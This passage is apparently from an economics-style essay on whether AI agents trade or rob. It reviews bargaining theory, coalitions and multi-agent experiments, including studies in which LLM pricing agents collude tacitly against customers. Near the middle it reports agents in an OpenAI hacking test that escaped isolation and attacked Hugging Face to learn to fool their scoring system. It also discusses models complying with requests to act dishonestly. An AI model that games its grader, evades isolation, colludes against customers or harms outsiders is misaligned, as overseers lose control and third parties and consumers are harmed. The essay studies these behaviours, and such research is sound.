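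Proving military strength is harder, because disclosure can reduce it. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of rebels who reveal where their money comes from, which lets the government cut it off. Similarly, an AI that revealed a security hole it could exploit would lose the advantage as soon as engineers fixed the hole. Inspectors would need a way to confirm an AI's strength without learning how to take that strength away.

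If one side learns during negotiations that its opponent is weak, it may attack instead of signing. Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani showed that a mediator can reduce this danger by collecting private messages from both sides and announcing only a recommended settlement, which conceals some of what each side said. The mediator still can't guarantee peace when the two sides' strengths are too uncertain. Both sides must also trust the mediator to keep their secrets, which may be difficult if one of them built it.

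A mediator could also keep a public register of commitments and reject any that conflict with an earlier one. This would prevent two agents from both committing to 60, but the first to register would get the larger share. The agents would therefore race to register, and one that expected to lose might refuse to use the register.

### Making a breakdown less harmful

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, that doesn't require the two sides to agree on fair shares. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes it as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, regardless of the strategies they started with. It reduces the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power.

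Suppose the two agents that might each demand 60 agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will divide the 100 units equally instead of fighting.

| Commitments | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent commits | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one commits to 60 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Both commit to 60 | 40 each | 50 each |

If each attempt to commit succeeds half the time, the agreement raises each agent's average payoff from 47.5 to 50. Neither has a reason to break it after a clash, since 50 is more than either could expect from fighting.

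The middle row is hard to keep unchanged, because an agent that knows a clash will bring it 50 has no reason to accept 40. An agent that expected to commit first would then lose its advantage, and might reject the agreement as a result. Both agents must therefore keep bargaining as if a clash still meant war. They could do this by appointing AI representatives that treat a clash as worth only 40. Researchers call such a representative's substitute aim a surrogate goal, and DiGiovanni includes training an AI to have one in a list of abilities that developers might create.

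Each side also has to check that the other's representative has the surrogate goal. Otherwise one side could secretly appoint a tougher negotiator and take advantage of the softer consequences. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies a setting where the two sides can verify commitments only afterwards. It gives fast methods for deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists in some cases, but proves that the problem is computationally hard in others.

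DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people directing them, could make commitments that rule out such an agreement before anyone proposes it, or could undermine the other side's incentive to agree. For example, an agent might refuse to make clashes less harmful unless it got a larger share, which would start a new dispute over how to divide the gain from avoiding war.

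## Cooperation among some agents at the expense of others

The five premises concern two agents. With three or more, each agent can choose its partners, and some may gain more by joining together against the rest than by trading with everyone.

Game theorists use a concept called the core to describe which bargains could last in such a group. A division of the total is in the core if no agent or group of agents could do better by leaving and acting on its own, assuming that the members of any group can make binding agreements with each other. The core may contain many divisions, and it doesn't predict which one the agents will choose.

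Suppose two strong agents act as one group and can produce 120 units together with a third, weak agent. If property is secure, the strong pair can make 80 without the weak agent, and the weak agent can make 20 alone. The pair won't accept less than 80 and the weak agent won't accept less than 20, so if all three cooperate, the weak agent gets between 20 and 40.

Now suppose the pair can seize the weak agent's resources and make 115 with them. The pair then won't accept any deal that gives them less than 115, and the weak agent would have nothing without a deal.

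| | Strong pair without a deal | Weak agent without a deal | All three together | Weak agent's share in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property is secure | 80 | 20 | 120 | 20 to 40 |
| The pair can seize resources | 115 | 0 | 120 | 0 to 5 |

The three agents still produce the most by working together, but the weak one may get almost nothing. If it needed 10 units to survive, no division in the core would give it enough. If dealing with it used up more than 5 of the pair's units, the pair would do better to rob it.

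Two strong agents might be able to rob a weak one together even if neither could do it alone. One might be good at breaking into computers and the other at running the factories they captured. So the differences in ability that let two AI systems gain from trade could also help them take what people own.

### Rivals for the weak agent's business

The weak agent does much better if the strong ones compete. Suppose property is secure and each strong agent can make 40 alone or 80 in partnership with the weak one, which has time for only one partner. The total is still 120, because the strong agent left out makes 40.

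If the weak agent gets 30 from its partner, the other strong agent can offer it 35 and keep 45, which is more than the 40 it would make alone. The first strong agent can then offer 38. The bidding ends when the weak agent gets 40, which is now the only division in the core. Because the strong agents compete, the weak agent gets the whole gain from trade. If they had united, they could have held it down to 20.

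If strong AI systems compete with each other, people could take their business elsewhere, which might protect them. Thompson's example of people moving to a rival AI's area relies on similar competition, although the AIs in his example take a share of people's output without paying.

Rivalry between strong agents protects a weak agent less reliably when the strong agents can also combine to seize its resources. Suppose either strong agent could shelter the weak one from the other and still make a joint total of 80 with it, while the two strong agents could rob it and make 115 between them. If they plan to split the 115 evenly, the weak agent can offer one of them 65 to change sides, keeping 15 for itself. The other strong agent would then have 40, so it can offer the defector 70 to return, keeping 45 for itself.

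No division would end this bidding. A stable division would have to give the three possible pairs at least 115, 80 and 80 units, or 275 in total. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so this sum counts every share twice, and the three agents would need at least 137.5 units in total. They have only 120, so the core (the set of stable divisions) is empty. The weak agent might get a protector or nothing, depending on which alliance can last.

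### When strong agents can collude

The fourth premise also applies to strong agents that agree not to bid against each other, since each could gain by breaking the agreement. In the example with secure property, they could pay the weak agent just over 20 and share a gain of almost 20 in every round. An agent that secretly offered slightly more could take nearly the whole gain once, but open bidding would then leave the strong agents with no gain.

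If n strong agents share the gain equally and d is the discount factor from one round to the next, then:

value of colluding = (20/n)/(1 − d)

value of breaking the agreement = 20

Colluding is at least as good as cheating for n agents when their discount factor, d, is at least 1 − 1/n. Two agents need a discount factor of 0.5, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9. Collusion is also harder when agents are slow to notice cheating. If a cheat could keep the whole gain for five rounds before the others reacted, two agents would need about 0.87.

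Strong agents are most likely to collude rather than compete when there are few of them, they deal often, and they can quickly detect and punish one that offers the weak agent better terms. Collusion also requires that newcomers can't easily enter and bid for the weak agent's business. AI systems might meet several of these conditions. Software can check a rival's prices every minute, and programs that read each other's code might be able to make binding promises to collude.

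### Software that keeps prices high

Economists have tested whether pricing software can reach such an arrangement without being told to, with customers in the place of the weak agent. They compare the software's prices with the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the sellers would charge.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both returned to the high price.

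Some economists doubted that these programs were coordinating, because software that hasn't tried enough alternatives can also get stuck at a high price. The programs also needed long and costly training. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites evidence from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations in local markets with two sellers, margins rose after both sellers adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

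Language models don't need long training to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions asked each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions their profits came close to those of a monopoly. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting the competitor could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

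To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned the simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the aim of avoiding price wars was probably part of the cause. Another result fits the theory less well: agents that put less weight on future profits should have more reason to undercut, but the average price was almost the same with an instruction to prefer earlier profits (1.685) as without it (1.689).

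The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026 the same researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. The agents charged an average price of 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, and captured about 43 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made.

Real competitors may use different models, which could make it harder for them to settle on a price. Lee tested this with four sellers and models from four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, the results varied widely.

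| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit captured |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted above even the monopoly level, where they lost too many customers, so they weren't competing harder. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not apply to stronger models.

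Mixing models in a market didn't reliably bring back competition. Compared with single-model markets of the same models, mixed markets were more collusive when they included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, and less collusive when they included Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down. A market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

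The sellers also divided the gain unequally. Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which charged a few cents less and won more customers. Each seller had reason to undercut the others. If three charged the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth charged 1.50, the fourth would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and cut each rival's to 0.08, roughly the competitive level. If the rivals responded by competing forever, that price cut would be unprofitable for a seller with a discount factor above about 0.54.

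Customers lose more than the sellers gain. In Lee's market, about 2 percent of customers buy nothing at the competitive price, compared with 24 percent at the monopoly price. Collusion therefore reduces the total gains from trade as well as changing who gets them.

Competition law may not cover this behaviour, because it generally requires proof of an agreement. Telling the software not to collude may not work either. *Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, studied markets in which language models choose how much to produce. Lee reports that a ban written into the models' instructions didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. *Institutional AI* also describes work in which online platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, harming consumers without an explicit agreement.

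These experiments show that software working for rival firms can cooperate at their customers' expense. The researchers gave the agents the goal of making a profit, so the results are weaker evidence of what an AI would do with goals of its own.

### An AI that can't control its helpers

A strong AI might build helpers instead of relying on allies. The economist Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that it may decide against building them because it couldn't control them.

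In his model, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without losing anything itself. An AI that wants paperclips starts with no power, and can gain it only by switching on a second AI that specialises in acquiring power. The second AI would have a different goal, want more resources than the paperclip AI has, and become the stronger of the two. It would therefore take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's.

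The paperclip AI foresees this and leaves the specialist switched off, but it can safely switch on an AI that researches better ways to make paperclips, because that AI wouldn't gain power over it. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would then have to get its resources through voluntary trade, so its existence couldn't make people worse off.

Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI designed a specialist to hand over whatever it seized, the specialist could never be certain it had gathered enough, so it might keep using resources to gain more power. He accepts that his argument fails if an AI can improve itself without losing its original goal, because it would then not need a separate specialist. Thompson assumes that a superintelligent AI could control any agents it delegated to, and calls this the harder case.

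An AI might also switch on a specialist that it can control only imperfectly. Suppose the AI has 40 units, and a loyal specialist would seize another 35 for it, while a disloyal one would take everything. The AI gains on average by switching the specialist on if the chance of loyalty is above 40/75, or about 53 percent. Gans's result depends on the AI being sure that it would lose.

His model also rules out coalitions. Two AIs that were each too weak to rob people might do so together. Neither would have to create anything stronger than itself, so fear of losing control of a helper wouldn't stop them.

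### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how AI agents cooperated at an outsider's expense in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how to fool the system they thought would score their work.

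The incident is weak evidence of trade between agents with different goals. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one model, and many shared the aim of cheating the scoring system. Each had its own task to pass, so their interests weren't identical, and some did exchange information and help. But they often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues found little sign of agents trying to free-ride on the others' work.

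Some agents even ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. A few of these agents thought they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose, but they also had nothing to gain from the results. One researcher suggested that the agents might have acted this way because they were trained to collaborate in certain situations, though the investigation didn't test this. The agents behaved more like the copies described earlier that share a goal and divide the work without bargaining.

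## What AI agents do in experiments when trade pays

Experimenters choose what each AI agent wants and what it can make and take, which makes it easier to tell why agents cooperate. Most of these experiments test whether agents find gains from trade (the first premise) or keep their bargains (the fourth), and some test whether they can agree on terms (the fifth). They bear less on the other two premises, because researchers usually fix the cost of keeping an agent running, and in many experiments an agent has no way to seize another's resources.

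An agent may cooperate because the payoffs reward it, because its training made it agreeable, or because it was instructed to. The gains-from-trade argument relies only on the payoffs. If an agent cooperates even when cheating would pay, something else must explain its cooperation, and the next round of training could change that behaviour. The best evidence of whether payoffs matter comes from experiments that change them but keep the same agents and instructions.

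### Learning to trade from nothing

In textbook models, traders already know how to trade. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether AI agents built at DeepMind could learn to trade by trial and error. At the start, the agents didn't know what their actions did or that the other agents had goals.

The agents learned to produce goods, swap them and consume the ones they preferred. When the researchers changed supply or demand, production and prices mostly moved in the direction economics predicts. Prices also came to differ between regions, and some agents learned to buy goods where prices were low and carry them to where prices were high.

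This is good evidence for the first premise, because these agents had never read about markets and nobody told them to trade. But the researchers had given them special actions for making offers, as well as different tastes and abilities, so that there were gains from trade to find.

Trade can also survive some theft. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one trial in which two agents swapped fruit for greens while a third got in their way. The third agent left them alone when it could collect some of the greens. The traders tolerated the theft because they would have lost the chance to trade if they had defended the food. The third agent in effect taxed them, much like the ruler in Thompson's model.

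### Language models that work for their energy

Language models are trained on a lot of text about trade, so they don't have to discover it in the same way. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied whether agents based on these models would trade without being given a market or told how to behave. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six identical agents based on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day to stay active and dropped out if it had none left. Agents could gain energy by solving the three hacking puzzles available each day. They could also send messages, vote and give each other energy, but they couldn't steal it.

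In the twelve main worlds, which had puzzles, the agents made 86 energy transfers, some of them loans. Agents in two of these worlds transferred nothing. Of the 34 transfers to agents without enough energy for the next day's charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to cover it. In an additional world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages but transferred no energy.

Because the agents were identical, comparative advantage gave them no reason to trade. A loan could still benefit both sides, since a few units are worth more to an agent about to drop out than to one with plenty. But some of the transfers may have been gifts.

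Zhang and Shang also tested whether the agents were responding to the instructions or to the consequences. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents helped one another stay active. But when running out of energy had no effect, the agents made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. They competed for access to the puzzles instead. They made 36 promises of access, of which the researchers counted 9 as kept and 1 as clearly broken. Each of these comparisons used only four worlds, and there was just one world without puzzles.

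These worlds also illustrate the second premise. In the twelve main worlds, an agent used about 5 units of energy a day, including the charge for running its model, but earned only about 1.2. The average agent lasted 11 days. Lending can keep one agent going longer, but it can't sustain a group that uses more energy than it earns.

Identical agents can also gain by specialising, as Adam Smith's pin-makers did. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports that language-model agents settled into stable roles without anyone coordinating them, even when they all had the same skills, and did so faster when their skills complemented one another. But a stable division of labour counts as trade only if the agents exchange what they produce.

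### A market where traders can cheat

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) let agents take goods without giving anything in return. They put 18 agents based on DeepSeek-V3 in a market with three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one good. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and earned 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. Ng and Shen instructed the agents to maximise their own points and told them they had no obligation to cooperate.

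An honest one-for-one swap earned each side 2 points. An agent that received an offer could instead take the goods and send nothing, which earned it 3 points. Cheating therefore gained it at most 1 extra point, the point it would have spent making its own unit, and could lose it a partner worth 2 points in every later round. Agents could remember who had cheated them and had only seven to nine possible partners each, so honesty was the better choice unless they cared little about the future.

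After 50 rounds, the researchers began adding saboteurs that always cheated, until 16 of the 34 agents were saboteurs. They also tried adding rules to the market. The table shows the average points an honest agent earned over the whole run.

| Rule added to the market | Points |
|---|---|
| A mediator that carries out swaps | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop partners and find new ones | 1,352 |
| An automatic regulator fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
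| None (agents can only send messages) | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for cheating | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Agents can pay to file complaints | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

Trade continued in the market without formal rules, although Ng and Shen had expected self-interested agents to cheat each other there. Honest agents' earnings fell only from 6.4 points a round before the saboteurs arrived to 5.7 in the last 50 rounds. This fits the payoffs, which rewarded agents for staying honest with partners they would meet again.

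Contracts did worse than no rules at all. Agents had to propose, review and sign each one, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market without rules. They also broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due, although saboteurs may have committed some of those breaches. Salib and Goldstein expect contract law to matter most between strangers, but these agents dealt repeatedly with a few partners they knew, so contracts added work to swaps that were mostly safe already.

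The ranking is uncertain because Ng and Shen ran each market only once. In a later test they replaced the simple saboteurs with ones based on language models, and the first version increased honest agents' earnings by 14 percent. Differences of that size may therefore be chance. The experiment also tests the fourth premise more than the third, because a cheat could take only the goods its partner had offered and could not raid other agents' stores or force them to work.

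### Worlds that allow robbery

In some simulations, agents can choose between peaceful dealings and force. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), language-model agents choose whether to farm, rob or trade. Agents in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) can gather plants, hunt, give energy to others, fight or rob. An agent that starts a fight loses energy even if its attack fails, and its chance of success depends on how strong it is relative to its target.

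In two other simulations, agents can give to others instead of taking from them, which is trade only if the giver gets something in return. *TerraLingua* (2026) lets agents give energy to their neighbours or take it from them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents can share energy or kill nearby agents to take their energy, and the instructions don't tell them to survive.

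These designs come closest to the third premise. But counting robberies in one such world can't show whether trading is more profitable than robbing, because the designer decides how much a robbery yields and how often it succeeds. Researchers would need to raise the yield in steps while keeping the gains from trade fixed. If agents started robbing at about the point where it became profitable, self-interest would explain why they had been peaceful before. An agent that never robbed, whatever the yield, would be following its training or its instructions.

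In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) studied a game without production or trade. In each round, agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The outcomes ranked in the same order as in Salib and Goldstein's model of humans and a misaligned AI, and being the only one to attack was best. Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, with 80 games for each version.

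| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with three agents | 81% |
| Two agents, told there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds, with public messages | 42.5% |

In the first version, almost every attack came in the first round. Part of the increase with three agents came from having one more agent that could attack. The non-binding messages reduced attacks by about a third, as one would expect if some agents wanted peace but needed more confidence that the other side did too. A known last round increased attacks, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

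These results don't show that AI agents would attack a valuable trading partner. Chupilkin told the agents how the outcomes ranked but not how much each was worth, so the agents couldn't tell whether lasting peace was worth more than the prize for attacking.

### Cooperation that the payoffs don't explain

Many experiments use a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a player always scores higher by cheating. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They ran 100 trials with each.

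| Developer | Ordinary model cooperated | Reasoning model cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95 times | 16 times |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, without and with thinking) | 96 times | 3 times |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3 times | 0 times |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with thinking) | 100 times | 96 times |

The payoffs can't explain why GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, so the cause must be its training or the wording of the task. The lower figure for o1 isn't evidence against the gains-from-trade argument, which implies that a self-interested agent will cheat in a game like this one.

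Li and Shirado also tested groups of four over ten rounds. In each round, an agent could keep its points or put them into a pot, which the researchers doubled and shared equally. Groups of o1 agents cooperated about 20 percent of the time and averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 agents earned less.

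The agents seem to have failed to find gains that were available. But the researchers told them only that "future interactions are uncertain," not that they would play several rounds. An agent that doesn't know it will meet its partners again has little reason to build trust.

### Changing the incentives

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated incentives from training more cleanly in *CoopEval*. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four games in which a player gains by cheating if the game is played once. They always told the models to maximise their own points, but varied the arrangements for enforcing cooperation. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperating the models achieved on average.

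| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single game with no enforcement | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners, whose records are visible | 32% |
| Changing partners, with their earlier partners' records visible too | 23% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts that pay or charge agents for their choices | 80% |

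Without enforcement, the newer models nearly always cheated, whether or not they used reasoning. The same models cooperated much more when cooperating benefited them, and in their written reasoning they most often mentioned their own gains. This strongly supports the fourth premise, because it shows that the right incentives can make capable models keep bargains even when they are instructed to be selfish.

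Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others. The population reached at least 99 percent of the possible gain with repeated games, mediators or contracts, but only 2 percent with no enforcement. Competition between AI systems could therefore spread either honesty or cheating, depending on which the rules reward.

Each combination of models, game and arrangement had only three trials, so the averages are more reliable than any single result. Contracts worked much better in Tewolde and colleagues' games than in Ng and Shen's market. The agents there voted on one contract before playing, and the program then applied its payments automatically, so the agents had less work to do and could not avoid paying.

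### When the game is about to end

If incentives explain cooperation, agents should cooperate less when they are unlikely to meet again. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 70 and 90 percent in repeated games and found little effect on cooperation. That fits the theory, because in their prisoner's dilemma cooperating can be in an agent's interest whenever the chance is at least 50 percent.

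Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which the players were language models and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. The payoffs were the same as in Salib and Goldstein's sale (3 each for honest trade and 5 for cheating an honest partner), so the threshold was again 50 percent. The chance of another round was above that threshold in some tournaments (90 or 75 percent) and below it in others (25 percent).

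The models played differently when they expected shorter games, and often gave the length as a reason for their choices. Google's Gemini models adapted most readily and exploited partners that were too trusting. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which hurt them badly when they were surrounded by cheats. Incentives could therefore explain how the Gemini models behaved, but the OpenAI models' cooperation looks more like a habit from training. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main tournaments once, with models that are now old, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

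An agent can also consider the future and still misjudge its partner. In one match with a 75 percent chance of another round, Gemini cheated because the game might end soon and its opponent seemed likely to cheat. But the opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat and would have returned Gemini's cooperation.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in games where they knew which round would be last. With the same payoffs as before, an agent that plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat gets 30 points by always cooperating and only 14 by always cheating. It does best by cooperating for nine rounds and cheating in the tenth, which earns 32. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in ten-round games of this kind.

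| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 99% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro came closest to following the payoffs. GPT-5 Nano cheated even when cooperation would have earned it more, so its cheating doesn't show that honesty fails to pay. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round, when it had nothing to gain, because its training made cooperation a goal in itself, but accepts that the model may just not have reasoned about the end of the game. Claude rarely cooperated with a partner that had just cheated, so its opponents' cheating may explain part of the fall in its cooperation by the last round.

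Cooperation also changed a lot between model versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 percent. A company that upgrades its trading agent could get one that is much less honest or much more trusting, even if its customers and contracts stay the same. The comparison between models is rough because the most advanced ones had only one trial per combination of game and opponent, and faced a different set of opponents from the smaller models.

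*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also found that recent models tended to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This is consistent with the results of Tewolde and colleagues, whose models cheated heavily in single games but cooperated much more in repeated ones. Instructions may matter too. The sample prompt Affonso prints gives the rules and payoffs but doesn't tell the model to maximise its own points.

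### Agreeing on a price

Agents that keep their bargains still have to agree on terms. The models Affonso tested also played a game in which two sides each demand a share of a sum at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the sum, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 percent on average. Two agents that each demanded 41 percent would reach a deal but leave 18 percent of the sum unclaimed.

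When models played against each other, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less in this game. Two agents that each demanded 51 percent would get nothing, even if both were honest.

Larger markets might correct such mistakes, because a trader can look for a better offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when their offers meet. The models' markets didn't reliably settle at the price where supply equals demand, and did worse than markets of human traders. When prices miss that level, some sales that would benefit both buyer and seller may never happen. Collusion among sellers to keep prices high, as in the studies of price collusion, is only one possible reason that prices miss it.

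Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market closer to ordinary commerce. Customers' AI agents search for businesses, ask questions, possibly negotiate and then pay, while other agents act for the businesses. The simulation is designed to measure how much customers gain and how easily biases or manipulation can mislead their agents. A customer whose agent never finds the best seller can lose much of the gain from trade before bargaining starts.

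The product an AI shopping agent buys can also depend on the model behind it. Affonso cites a study by Allouah and colleagues in which one fitness tracker accounted for 45 percent of purchases when Claude Sonnet 4 was the shopper and 6 percent when GPT-5.1 was. If customers wanted the same things in both cases, at least one of the models was often choosing badly for them.

In such markets, people set the agents' goals and may tell them to cheat. Affonso also cites research by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79 to 98 percent of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42 percent for human agents. A model that kept every bargain in a laboratory might therefore break one if its user asked it to, so a trading partner would also need a reason to trust the user.
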